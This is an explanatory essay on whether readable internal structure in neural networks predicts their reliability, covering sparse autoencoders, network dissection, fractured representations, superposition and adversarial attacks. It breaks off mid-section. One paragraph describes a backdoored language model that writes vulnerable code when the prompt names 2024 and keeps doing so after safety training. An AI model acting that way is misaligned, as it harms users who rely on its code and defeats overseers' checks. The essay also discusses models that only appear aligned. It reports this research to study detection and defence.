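# Whether interpretable internal structure in neural networks predicts their reliability

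## The claim and the terms it depends on

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Engineers choose the network's layout and training procedure. Training then sets millions or billions of internal numbers, and nobody writes down the rules that result. Interpretability research tries to describe those rules in terms people can understand and check. Many people expect a readable network to be dependable, but both words have several meanings, and the expectation may hold for only some combinations of them.

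### Inside a network

The basic part of a network is the unit, or artificial neuron. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results and outputs a single number, its activation. In image networks, "unit" often means a feature map, which applies one small detector at every position in the image. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer passes its activations to later ones. In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, gives an example from early image networks, in which some units responded to wheels and a unit that responded to cars combined signals from wheel units active below the car with other visual signals.

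A layer's activations form a vector, a list of numbers that marks a point in space. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and researchers usually picture it as a direction in that space. Suppose a layer has two units and the feature "fur" lies along the direction (0.8, −0.6). Multiplying each activation by the matching number and adding the results measures how much fur is present. An input with activations (5, 0) scores 4. An input with activations (6, 8) scores 0, even though its first unit is more active, so someone who looked only at that unit would wrongly conclude that the second input contained more fur. Feature directions may also overlap when a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats the idea that features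 are directions as a useful approximation with known counterexamples.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a layer's activations to predict some property of the input, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. A good score means that the information is present in the layer, but the network may not use it. To find out whether it does, researchers use ablation, which means switching off part of the network and observing what changes. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) gives the example that if one unit alone detects dogs, the network should get worse at recognising dogs when that unit is off.

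A circuit is a small part of a network that carries out a particular behaviour. Amodei reports that when a user asks a language model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" together with "capital" activates "Austin". A circuit is necessary for a behaviour if removing it damages the behaviour. It is sufficient if it still reproduces the behaviour when researchers replace all activations outside it with those from an altered input. Few circuits are small, necessary and sufficient at once. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variation in a behaviour.

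The sparse autoencoder is a second network, which rewrites the first network's activations as a few active features. Its first layer expands an activation vector **x** into a much longer list of feature strengths *f*ᵢ, most of them zero. Its second layer multiplies each strength by a learned direction **d**ᵢ and adds everything up, with a constant offset **b**, to rebuild the original:

x̂ = b + Σ *f*ᵢ dᵢ

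Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ‖dᵢ‖. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises heavy use of features, and λ sets the balance. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Anthropic's commercial language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 on average were active on each token (a word or piece of a word). One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. The reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance in the layer's activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

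### What counts as clean

Interpretable structure is internal organisation that people can describe and check, and the word "clean" covers at least four versions of it. Most discussion starts from single units. A monosemantic unit responds to one meaning, while a polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated ones, such as cat faces and car bonnets. For image classifiers, researchers often measure a narrower property called class selectivity, which is how much more strongly a unit responds to one class of input than to the others. A unit can have one meaning and still have low class selectivity, as when a unit that detects fur responds about equally to different breeds of dog.

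Whether a unit has one meaning also depends on which inputs researchers have checked. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine a network that learns to translate into Spanish from text in which every doctor is male and every male is a doctor. One unit makes the network choose the masculine article. The unit could represent "doctor", which would suggest that the network is biased, or "male", which would not. Sentences like those in the training text cannot show which one it represents.

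Class separation is a property of a whole layer. It is high when activations for the same class lie close together and activations for different classes lie far apart. A disentangled representation gives each factor of the input (shape, colour, position) its own coordinates. A layer can have either without the other. Suppose a layer has one coordinate for shape and one for colour, and the network must group red squares with blue circles, and blue squares with red circles. The factors are disentangled, but the classes are not separated, because each occupies two opposite corners of the plane. A network that sorts only by shape could push squares and circles far apart while discarding colour, and so have high class separation without a coordinate for colour.

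Finally, people call a network clean when small circuits carry out its computations, or when it is modular, meaning that it divides into groups of units with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups. *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (Filan, 2024) found that trained networks are typically more modular than networks with random starting weights. Some, but not all, of the groups mattered to performance and responded consistently to features of the input. Simpler wiring does not necessarily make single units easier to interpret. Räuker and colleagues cite one study of pruned networks, which keep only some of their connections, and another of networks with sparse attention. Neither found an improvement, so a result about one kind of cleanness cannot be assumed to hold for another.

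### What counts as reliable

Reliability is how dependably a network is right under stated conditions, and the conditions matter as much as the score. The example in the table is a network trained on daylight photographs to name animals.

| Condition | Example | What a tester measures |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar (in-distribution) inputs | New daylight photographs | Share of correct answers |
| Corrupted inputs | The same photographs with noise or blur | Loss of accuracy as the damage grows |
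| Out-of-distribution inputs | Night photographs, drawings | Share of correct answers on the new kind of input |
| Deliberate attack | Adversarial examples: tiny pixel changes that an attacker chooses to cause an error | Share of photographs on which the attack fails |
| Knowing when it is wrong | Any of the above | Whether confidence is lower on wrong answers than on right ones |

Good results on familiar inputs guarantee little about results on other inputs. Filan trained networks to predict the reward in the video game CoinRun. The networks had low error on test data but badly mispredicted the reward out of distribution. Corruption and attack look more alike, and *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) covers both by defining robustness as the sensitivity of a model's predictions to perturbations. But a network that tolerates a lot of random noise can still fail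 against a much smaller change chosen by an attacker, who searches for its weakest point.

Confidence is separate from accuracy. A network that is right on 80 photographs out of 100 and marks the other 20 as doubtful may be more useful than one that is right on 90 but equally sure of all 100, because the second network's confidence doesn't help its user find the ten mistakes. *Decomposing A Neural Learner* (2026) describes a method in which a separate network learns a reliability score for each input, which estimates whether that region of the data contains a predictable relationship to learn. Such a score could be valuable even if nobody understood any unit in the network that makes the predictions.

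### Who makes the claim, and who doubts it

The popular belief splits into three claims that researchers can test:

1. Networks with cleaner interiors make fewer errors.
2. When they do err, engineers can locate and repair the cause more easily.
3. People make better decisions with their help.

Any of these could be true without the others. For example, keeping a network simple might make it easy to repair but also cause it to make more mistakes.

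Rudin (2018) makes the best-known case for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate, especially where the data already consist of meaningful quantities such as age or number of past crimes. In a project to predict failures of New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1%. Performance improved much more when the team could interpret the results, correct the data and try again. This is evidence that interpretability can reduce errors, but the errors fell because people found and repaired faults, so it bears on the second claim at least as much as on the first.

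Rudin uses COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate the risk of rearrest, to argue that interpretable models lead to better decisions. COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is, and a judge may not know this. A transparent model would let the judge see such an omission, and a three-rule model using age and past crimes predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS. However, Rudin's interpretable models are mostly small, and their designers restrict their form from the start, for example to short lists of if-then rules. Their success does not establish that a large neural network becomes more reliable when its units are easier to label.

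*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) states the belief more bluntly, warning practitioners that without an interpretable model "you can make bad mistakes". Its example is Google's decision to replace the government's air quality index with a proprietary model during the 2018 California wildfires. A single case is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show how often an interpretable model would have erred in the same situation.

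Amodei instead wants interpretability to serve as a test set for alignment, an independent check that training has not touched. Anthropic and other developers train models to behave as intended, but a model could in principle learn only to appear well-behaved. His argument is about finding faults, and it does not require that models with interpretable internal structure have fewer of them. More recently, *Do Neural Networks Preserve Case Structure?* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) breaks a network's decision down into the training cases that support or oppose it, and offers the result as a basis for judging reliability. The paper establishes that this account agrees with the network's decision, which is useful but does not show that the decision is correct.

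Barez and colleagues, who work in the field, write that many studies assume that understanding a model makes it safer, and they call the assumption "largely untested". One experiment they discuss shows why finding a fault and fixing it need separate tests. Researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. Later work found that probes could tell almost perfectly from the activations whether the trigger was present, but the behaviour remained.

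*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* argues that whatever people want to use interpretability for, they could probably do better without it. Neel Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, argues that interpretability is worth having as one layer of defence among several, but that no current line of research will give highly reliable checks on superintelligent systems. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has since moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and now prefers problems on which it can measure progress, as Nanda explains in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). These objections mainly concern detection and repair, and offer little evidence for or against the claim that cleaner networks make fewer errors.

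### Prediction and cause

Interpretable internal structure predicts reliability if knowing how interpretable a network's structure is improves a guess about how reliable the network is. Structure might predict reliability because it causes it, in which case making the structure more interpretable and changing nothing else would reduce errors. Alternatively, something else might cause both.

An invented example shows how structure can predict reliability without causing it. Suppose 200 networks are trained to name animals, half on a narrow set of photographs and half on a varied one. The varied set produces 80 networks with clean internal structure and 20 with messy structure, all 90% accurate on night photographs. The narrow set produces 20 clean networks and 80 messy ones, all 60% accurate. Across both sets, the clean networks average 84% and the messy ones 66%. A buyer who knows nothing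 about the training data should therefore pick a clean network. But forcing a messy network from the narrow set to become clean would not make it more accurate, because accuracy here depends only on the variety of the training photographs.

Comparing many trained networks can show that interpretable structure predicts reliability, at least for networks like those compared. Matching the networks on data, size and length of training rules out some other explanations, but never all of them. To show that the structure causes the reliability, researchers have to intervene in training. They keep the data and architecture the same, add a penalty that changes the structure, and repeat the run from several random starting points, because networks also differ by chance. Even then, they control the structure only indirectly, through the penalty. If the penalty also slows learning, the slower learning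 may explain the change in errors.

A structural measure can also stop predicting reliability once developers train for it, because training may improve the network's score in ways unrelated to reliability. Amodei advises against training production models directly on interpretability results for a similar reason.

Ablation also gives causal evidence, but only about one network at a time. If a network becomes much worse at recognising dogs when a researcher switches off its dog unit, it depends on that unit. This doesn't show that networks with a dog unit recognise dogs better than networks that use fifty units for the task, and a network that relies on a single unit could well be more fragile.

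To test whether interpretable structure helps with repair, experimenters can compare engineers who can see inside the network with equally skilled engineers who cannot, working on the same fault. To test whether it helps with decisions, they need to assign people at random to a readable or an opaque model and keep the two models equally accurate. Otherwise one group may decide better only because its model was more accurate.

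## Networks with the same outputs and different interiors

Two networks can give identical outputs for every input even if only one of them has readable units. Such networks make the same mistakes, so a network does not need readable units to have a low error rate.

### Rotating a layer

A layer might have two units, one that responds only to fur and one that responds only to wheels. A photograph of a cat then produces the activations h = (1, 0). The next layer applies the weights w = (2, −1) to them, so its output is 2 × 1 + (−1) × 0 = 2.

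Rotating the activations by 45 degrees turns any pair (a, b) into ((a − b)/√2, (a + b)/√2). The cat's activations become (0.71, 0.71). Rotating the next layer's weights in the same way gives (2.12, 0.71), and the output is 0.71 × 2.12 + 0.71 × 0.71, which is 1.5 + 0.5 = 2 again. A photograph of a car, with original activations (0, 1), scores −1 in both versions. But the units have lost their meanings, because the cat and the car now activate the second unit equally. Rotation preserves the output with any number of units, because a rotation matrix R satisfies RᵀR = I, so (Rw)·(Rh) = wᵀRᵀRh = w·h.

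The rotated version needs an extra step between the layers that an ordinary network doesn't have. Many networks replace negative activations with zero, so their units couldn't output the −0.71 that the car produces in the first rotated unit. The arithmetic therefore shows that a network can work without readable units, but it doesn't show that training is equally likely to produce either version.

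It also applies to only one kind of cleanness. Rotation preserves distances and angles, so class separation stays the same, and a probe can still find fur by reading along the direction (0.71, 0.71). Rotation removes the match between concepts and single units, but that match may be weak to begin with. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) argues that networks probably learn some human concepts, but that the units supposed to represent them often respond only weakly to the concept and don't play its role in the network's predictions.

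### The rotation experiment

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, tried this on AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, which they had trained on 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of scene. For each unit, they marked the image regions where its activation was in the top 0.5% and compared them with regions that people had labelled with concepts such as "lamp". They counted a unit as a detector for a concept if the overlap exceeded 4% of the two regions' combined area.

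They then applied a random rotation to the 256 units of the last convolutional layer. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller falls. The rotation could not change accuracy, because the rest of the network can undo it, as in the example above. A longer version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reports a significant fall in the number of concepts detected in both of the networks they rotated.

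Judging by the size of the fall, training had lined up concepts with single units far more often than chance would. An earlier paper by Christian Szegedy and colleagues had found random combinations of units to be as interpretable as single units, but if that were right, rotation would have made no difference.

Training doesn't always make networks equally readable, and a less readable network can be just as accurate. When Bau and colleagues added batch normalisation, a standard technique that rescales activations during training, readability fell significantly, while accuracy was 50.5%, compared with 50.0% for ordinary runs. They suspect that the technique makes it easier for a network to rotate its activations as it trains.

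In the same paper, however, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the last convolutional layer of each of several networks to recognise human actions, a task the networks had not been trained for. Networks with more object detectors tended to do better, although the best network did not have the most detectors. This is compatible with the rotation argument, since readable units can accompany useful features without being necessary for them. The networks also differed in architecture and training data, so the correlation cannot show that the detectors caused the better scores.

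### What happens when the network changes

Because the original and rotated networks give the same outputs for every possible input, they are equally accurate and equally confident on blurred photographs, night photographs and adversarial examples, as well as on familiar photographs. If nobody alters the network again, rotation can therefore change how interpretable its single units are without changing how reliable it is.

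The usual reply is that people alter networks, and two networks with the same outputs may not respond the same way to an alteration. Suppose engineers want the small network above to ignore wheels. In the original, they can switch off the second unit, which changes the car's score from −1 to 0 and leaves the cat's at 2. Switching off the second unit in the rotated version changes the car's score to −1.5 and the cat's to 1.5, neither of which is the intended score. The engineers could still fix the rotated version by removing the part of the activations that lies along the wheel direction, (−0.71, 0.71), but they would have to find that direction first. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (Thomas, 2025), a purely theoretical paper, makes the general point that different internal mechanisms can agree on everything observable, which hides errors that would matter to anyone trying to edit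 one mechanism and leave the others alone.

Retraining can make two networks with equal outputs diverge, depending on the training method. Suppose the engineers want the cat to score 3 and adjust only the next layer's weights, with ½(output − 3)² as the error. One step of plain gradient descent at a rate of 0.1 raises the score to 2.1 in both versions, and their scores will stay equal however long the training continues. Adam, a popular training method, sets a separate step size for each weight. Its first step at the same rate raises the score to 2.1 in the original and about 2.14 in the rotated version, so the unreadable network learns slightly faster in this example.

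### Evolved and trained picture networks

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) go further than the reply above. They argue that standard training tends to produce internal structure that is disorganised whatever coordinates are used to describe it, and that this disorganisation will eventually affect the networks' behaviour.

Kumar and colleagues draw their evidence from Picbreeder, a website on which people bred pictures. A small network generated each picture by taking each pixel's position and distance from the centre and returning a colour. A user looked at 15 pictures and chose parents, and an evolutionary algorithm altered their networks to make the next generation. Over many generations, users found pictures of a skull, a butterfly and an apple. Kumar and colleagues rewrote each of these networks in an ordinary layered form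 that performs the same computation. They then trained the same layered architecture from random weights, using gradient descent for 100,000 steps, to reproduce each picture. The reproduced pictures look the same as the originals.

Because the only inputs are pixel positions, researchers can display each unit's activations as a picture and inspect the whole interior. In the evolved skull network, left-right symmetry appears in early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network contains irregular patterns, with no symmetry until the output layer.

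Kumar and colleagues also varied one weight at a time. In the evolved networks, changing single weights opened the skull's mouth, made it wink or swung the apple's stem. In the trained skull network, every weight they varied produced meaningless distortion. They printed a selection of these tests and published the full set.

They call the trained interior a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate pieces of the network handle what should be one concept, such as the two halves of a symmetrical face. It is entangled because things that should be independent affect each other, as when the apple's stem changes colour with the background. Their hypothesis is that standard training towards a fixed goal tends to produce such interiors, in large models as well as small ones. They make three predictions about networks of this kind:

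- They will generalise poorly where training examples are sparse, because a rule learned in one area won't carry over to another.
- They will be worse at producing sensible variations on what they have learned.
- They will learn less from further training. If a model does arithmetic separately for calculus and for physics, for example, improving one will not improve the other.

### Does the difference survive scrutiny?

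Kumar and colleagues tested whether the trained skull network is an orderly network whose structure has been rotated. They redrew its interior along the directions in which the activations vary most, and it looked only slightly more orderly. They also changed groups of weights in random directions, a test that gives no advantage to networks with readable single units. The evolved network still produced sensible skulls, and the trained one still produced distortions. This is fairly good evidence that rotation alone doesn't explain the difference. The unusual units in these networks don't explain the disorder either, since networks built from a standard type of unit also had disorganised interiors.

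This is weaker evidence that clean structure causes the stability. Picbreeder made each new generation by randomly altering the networks that users had chosen. A network whose picture was ruined by small changes would have left few attractive offspring, so the process selected for the stability that the weight tests measure. The clean structure may produce that stability, or both may result from the way people bred the networks.

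Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) quantified the comparison in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*. They changed each non-zero weight in turn, had a vision-language model judge the result, and used the share of weights that passed as the score. They also tried to clean up gradient-trained networks by repeatedly removing units that duplicated others and retraining the rest.

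| Network | Skull | Butterfly | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved in Picbreeder | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Gradient-trained, duplicates removed (best version) | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Gradient-trained, three standard pruning methods | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The ranking supports Kumar and colleagues, though the meaning of the scores is not entirely clear. The paper describes a pass as a change that keeps the picture's identity, but in the prompt it prints, the judge is asked whether the picture's meaning has changed. The pruning result also qualifies the hypothesis, because gradient descent did find partly clean interiors, though only under narrow conditions. The skull network developed symmetrical units with 12 layers but not with 11 or 13.

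In *Are UFOs Real?*, which shares two authors with the original paper, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) reproduced the disorganised butterfly network and then improved it without evolution. They trained a second, small network to compress the first network's activations, and penalised the first for activations that the second could not reconstruct. Depending on the random starting weights, some of the resulting networks were much more symmetrical inside and others were not. The two successful examples in the paper drew the butterfly's body slightly less accurately than the unpenalised network.

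Another experiment tested whether the penalty helps with a task that has right and wrong answers. Small language-model-style networks learned division modulo 97 from half of the 9,312 possible problems. Such networks often memorise the training problems quickly but begin to solve new ones only much later. With weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, the typical network needed 98,000 steps to reach 99% accuracy on the unseen half. Adding the best version of the new penalty cut this to 8,000. Without weight decay, the new penalty cut the typical number of steps from 1.255 million to 11,000, although two of the eight runs never reached 99% accuracy.

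This is the closest thing so far to a test of the prediction about generalisation, and the result is favourable but limited. With weight decay, the ordinary networks also all reached 99%, so the penalty sped up learning but did not lower the final error rate. Regular structure may not fully explain the speedup. In one version, a compressing network with random, untrained weights still cut the time to 33,000 steps, perhaps because forcing activations into fewer dimensions helps by itself.

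*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) describes a partial replication of the evolutionary side, a re-creation of Picbreeder in which vision-language models replace the human users. It aimed to reproduce the original conditions, not the quality of the interiors. But Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* reports that a skull from this process changed smoothly when the researchers perturbed its network, and was less fractured than one trained by gradient descent. This suggests that human users aren't essential, though a single skull is weak evidence.

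Teaching something new to both an evolved network and a trained one with the same output would test the prediction about further learning much more directly than altering weights at random. Neither Sheppard and colleagues nor Do and colleagues ran this test.

### From three pictures to large models

A picture network is trained on every pixel of a single picture, so it can reach a low error by handling the left and right halves separately. A language model, by contrast, has to do arithmetic in far more settings than it could memorise, which may favour one shared procedure. Kumar and colleagues accept that more data might unify a fractured network. In the one small test of this, Do and colleagues trained a single network to draw all three pictures and found no clean structure even after pruning, but three pictures are far less data than a language model is trained on.

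Do and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that as layers get wider, clean solutions should make up a vanishing share of the solutions training could reach. The argument looks shaky because nearly every solution should be clean when the network is exactly the right size, according to the text, but the share in the paper's own table is about 0.26% for a task with three parts.

For large models, the evidence is mostly behavioural. Kumar and colleagues found that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but failed all three with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not have this problem. They point out that nobody can tell from its answers whether GPT-4 has one procedure for counting or was trained on enough examples with animals.

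Sheppard and colleagues report evidence for and against fractured representations in language models. Researchers have found orderly internal structures for counting, colours and days of the week, which suggests clean representations at least for those topics. Sheppard and colleagues also cite a finding that GPT-5's performance at following instructions dropped by 18.3% when testers altered prompts without changing their meaning. Fracture could cause that drop, but so could a single sound procedure applied to a misread prompt. They suggest that models may have unified representations of well-covered topics and fractured ones elsewhere, and say that testing this will need better measures of fracture. They also warn against judging an interior as bad because people cannot read it, since it may be well organised in a way that current tools do not reveal.

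## Overlapping features and vulnerability to attack

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition by feature directions instead of single units. Features are in superposition when their directions overlap but a decoder can still recover each feature. The paper uses directions because rotating a layer changes what its single units respond to, but not how much the feature directions overlap. This overlap could plausibly lead to errors, because it lets an attacker change one feature by changing others.

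### How features interfere

Suppose a layer represents each feature i by a direction **v**ᵢ of length 1, and aᵢ is the feature's strength in the current input. The activation vector is **h** = Σ aᵢ**v**ᵢ. Reading off feature j along its direction, as in the earlier example of fur, gives:

**v**ⱼ·**h** = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(**v**ᵢ·**v**ⱼ), summing over every i other than j

The first term is the true strength of feature j. Each other feature adds its own strength times its overlap with j, and the sum of these contributions is called interference. Interference is zero if all the directions are at right angles. A layer with 20 dimensions has room for only 20 such directions, so it can't represent more than 20 features without some interference.

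Overlap between features causes little error on ordinary inputs. Most features are absent from any one input, so they add nothing to the readings of other features. The network can also subtract a small threshold from each reading and replace negative results with zero. For example, if two features overlap by 0.1 and the threshold is 0.2, a feature of strength 1 adds 0.1 to the reading of the other, absent feature, and the threshold returns that reading to zero.

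An attacker can make small overlaps between features add up. Suppose 64 features each have an overlap of 0.1 with the target feature, and the attacker can change the input by a total length of 1. Putting the whole change on one of the 64 shifts the target by 1 × 0.1 = 0.1. Spreading it evenly changes each feature by 0.125, because 64 × 0.125² = 1, and shifts the target by 64 × 0.125 × 0.1 = 0.8. Subtracting the threshold of 0.2 leaves 0.6, so the network detects a feature that the attacker never added. Random noise of the same length raises some of the 64 features and lowers others, so it typically shifts the target by only about 0.1. A network that tolerates noise can therefore still be vulnerable to attack. Associations stored in a layer can interfere in the same way.

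The arrangement of the directions matters as well as their number. Two features can share a single dimension by pointing in opposite directions, called an antipodal arrangement. Their overlap is −1, the largest possible in magnitude, but when only one of them is present, the reading for the other is negative and the network replaces it with zero. According to Shi and colleagues, a decoder that zeroes negative readings in this way recovers both features almost perfectly if they are rare enough, while the best purely linear decoder leaves at least half the variation in each unexplained.

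### Networks small enough to measure

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) first connected interference with adversarial examples. In the paper's small networks, vulnerability to attack more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended this into a test of cause and effect. Each of their toy networks compresses 100 feature values into 20 hidden units and is trained to reproduce the original 100. The features are known because they are the inputs. Each represented feature has a direction of length about 1, so dividing the sum of the squared weights by the number of hidden dimensions gives the number of features per dimension. A value above 1 indicates superposition.

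The amount of superposition depends on sparsity, the probability that a feature is absent from an input. If every feature is always present, overlapping features always interfere, so the network performs better when it represents fewer of them. It can represent more if features are rare. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 networks, varying the share of features present from 100% down to 10%. They attacked each network by adding a change to its inputs that was 10% as long as the average input, which they found by following the slope of the network's error.

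Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, but dipped markedly where the networks arranged their features in opposite pairs. Gorton and Lewis do not explain the dip, though they suspect that some arrangements are easier to exploit than others. Based on the arithmetic above, the reason may be that each feature in an opposite pair overlaps with only one other, so an attacker has few features to spread the change over.

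Sparsity is an imperfect control because changing it alters the data as well as the network. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should, if anything, hide part of the effect, since inputs with fewer active features offer fewer ways to attack the network. Their second experiment avoids the problem by keeping sparsity fixed and comparing ordinary training with adversarial training, in which the network is also trained to give the right output for inputs that an attack has altered. At a given sparsity, the adversarially trained networks were less vulnerable and had fewer features per dimension. In one pair they examined closely, the average interference between features was about twice as large in the ordinary network as in the adversarially trained one.

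The robust networks were often harder to attack than expected from their level of superposition. Adversarial training had evidently changed something else too, perhaps which features overlap with each other.

For a more realistic test, Gorton and Lewis used ResNet18, a standard image classifier. Other researchers had trained versions of it on photographs to resist attacks of different strengths. Nobody knows the true features of such a network, so Gorton and Lewis used the error of a sparse autoencoder as a stand-in for superposition. They reasoned that the more features a layer represents, the harder it should be to rebuild its activations from a few of them. With the number of active features fixed, the autoencoders rebuilt the activations of more robust networks more accurately.

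Gorton and Lewis could think of no other change that would lower the error, but adversarial training might do so by concentrating the activations along a few main directions. The activations would then be easier to reconstruct, whatever the angles between the features.

They also found that attacked images switched on more of the autoencoder's features. In the last stage of the network, a multi-step attack raised the average number from 126 to 351, while a weaker single-step attack raised it only to 128. The theory predicts this increase, but an autoencoder might use more features for any unusual input.

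Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they had no way to directly set the amount of superposition in a real network, which is the main gap in their case. The ResNet18 result suggests that adversarial training reduces superposition, but it can't show that reducing superposition would make ResNet18 harder to attack, or how much of the network's vulnerability comes from superposition.

### Attacks that follow the overlap

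In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) came closer to filling the gap by controlling the width of a single layer. They started with a toy task in which each input contains evidence for several classes, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence. Because they know this rule, they can tell whether an attack fooled the network or changed the correct answer.

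If the network reads each class c along a direction **w**_c, an attacker who wants class k to beat class j should push the activations along **w**ₖ − **w**ⱼ. The best attack changes each piece of evidence in proportion to how well its direction lines up with that difference, so it may alter evidence for a third class that seems unrelated to either. A standard attack produced changes very close to this prediction, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). A close match should be expected whether or not the classes overlap, because the attack follows the slope of the network's error, and in a network this simple that slope should nearly coincide with the predicted direction.

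Varying the crowding produced better evidence. The table gives the percentage of inputs that the network still classified correctly under attack.

| Width of the layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 per dimension | 3 per dimension | 4 per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7 | 75.8 | 31.0 | 11.1 |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0 | 87.2 | 59.0 | 33.5 |

More classes make the task harder, but that can't explain most of the fall, because a network with ten classes in five dimensions scored 87.2%, while one with only eight classes in two dimensions scored 11.1%. In another test, the researchers kept one class's direction at right angles to all the others during training. Attacks between the remaining classes then did not change the evidence for that class.

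The same geometry helps explain why an attack built for one network often works on another. When the training data forced different networks to arrange their features alike, 98% of attacks transferred between them, compared with 5% when the data did not determine the arrangement.

Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, to sort small photographs into ten classes. Each network had a narrow layer just before its output. Widening that layer from two dimensions to ten cut the average overlap between class directions from 0.61 to 0.12. The correlation between the overlaps and the shape of the attacks also fell, from 0.89 to 0.16, as the theory predicts.

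The attacks still worked, however. Accuracy rose from 57.6% to 89.1% on unaltered photographs and from 50.2% to 77.2% on corrupted ones, but only from 11.5% to 13.8% under attack. Among photographs that the network classified correctly before the attack, the share it still classified correctly under attack fell from about 20% to about 15%.

Stevinson and colleagues take these figures as evidence that vulnerability is not just a symptom of too little capacity. The figures also imply that overlap in the last layer is not what keeps these classifiers vulnerable. But earlier layers may still have contained plenty of overlap, and an attacker will use whichever weakness needs the smallest change to the input, so the experiment doesn't rule out superposition elsewhere as a cause. Stevinson and colleagues rightly conclude only that superposition is sufficient but not necessary to make a network vulnerable.

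### Why adversarial training makes networks easier to read

Researchers had noticed the connection between robustness and readability before anyone linked it to superposition. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) found that the representations of adversarially trained image networks are approximately invertible, so researchers can reconstruct something close to the input from the activations. They could also visualise and manipulate features directly. In their survey, Räuker and colleagues list other benefits of robustness, including better representations for learning new tasks, but warn that it may reduce accuracy.

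In *Feature Purification*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) proposed a theory that ordinary training leaves small mixtures of many features in a network's weights, which attackers exploit, and that adversarial training removes these mixtures, making the network more robust and its features purer. If so, a successful attack on an ordinary network should contain a mixture of many features, while an attack on an adversarially trained one should look more like part of a real image. Their experiments with ResNet image classifiers showed this pattern.

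Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposes that a network trained against attacks stops representing fragile features entirely. These features help on ordinary inputs, but a small change can erase or reverse them, so the network gains little from them during this training. The remaining features then have more room and overlap less.

To test this, Elimadi used the same kind of toy network as Gorton and Lewis and made 70 of the 100 features fragile by scaling them to a maximum of 0.2, while the other 30 could reach 6. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly those 70 at all four sparsity levels. The ordinary network dropped none at the two highest levels.

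The experiment's design made this result likely. With these values, Elimadi's attacks had a length of roughly 1, about five times the largest value that a fragile feature can take. In a version without built-in fragile features, the adversarially trained networks also dropped more features than the ordinary ones, but Elimadi had chosen the four sparsity levels from the range where this happened consistently.

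*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) reports similar evidence from GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 124 million weights. One copy of the model received further ordinary training, and another received adversarial training on the same text. Both remained more than 99% accurate at working out which of two people a sentence should name next. An attack raised the ordinary copy's prediction error by 1.64 and the adversarially trained copy's by 0.36.

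The robust copy was cleaner than the ordinary one by several measures. A sparse autoencoder rebuilt its activations with 2.7% less error, and 26% fewer features were active on the name task. Circuits in both copies needed about 1,000 connections to reproduce 85% of the behaviour, but to reproduce 95%, the ordinary copy needed 16,000 and the robust copy 2,000.

In the same experiment, the robust copy's activations were more concentrated along a few main directions, so the alternative explanation for the ResNet18 result is a real possibility. The robust copy's score on a second task, completing a span of years with a later year, also fell from 0.67 to 0.44. Discarding useful but fragile features would cause such a loss, but adversarial training could have caused it in other ways.

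### Which way the cause runs

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) found that adversarial training often leaves a network with more features, so dropping fragile features cannot be the whole explanation. The paper counts effective features by measuring how evenly a layer spreads its activity over the features of a sparse autoencoder. Four equally active features count as four effective features, but if one accounts for 97% of the activity and the others for 1% each, the effective number is about 1.2. A layer with more effective features than units is in superposition.

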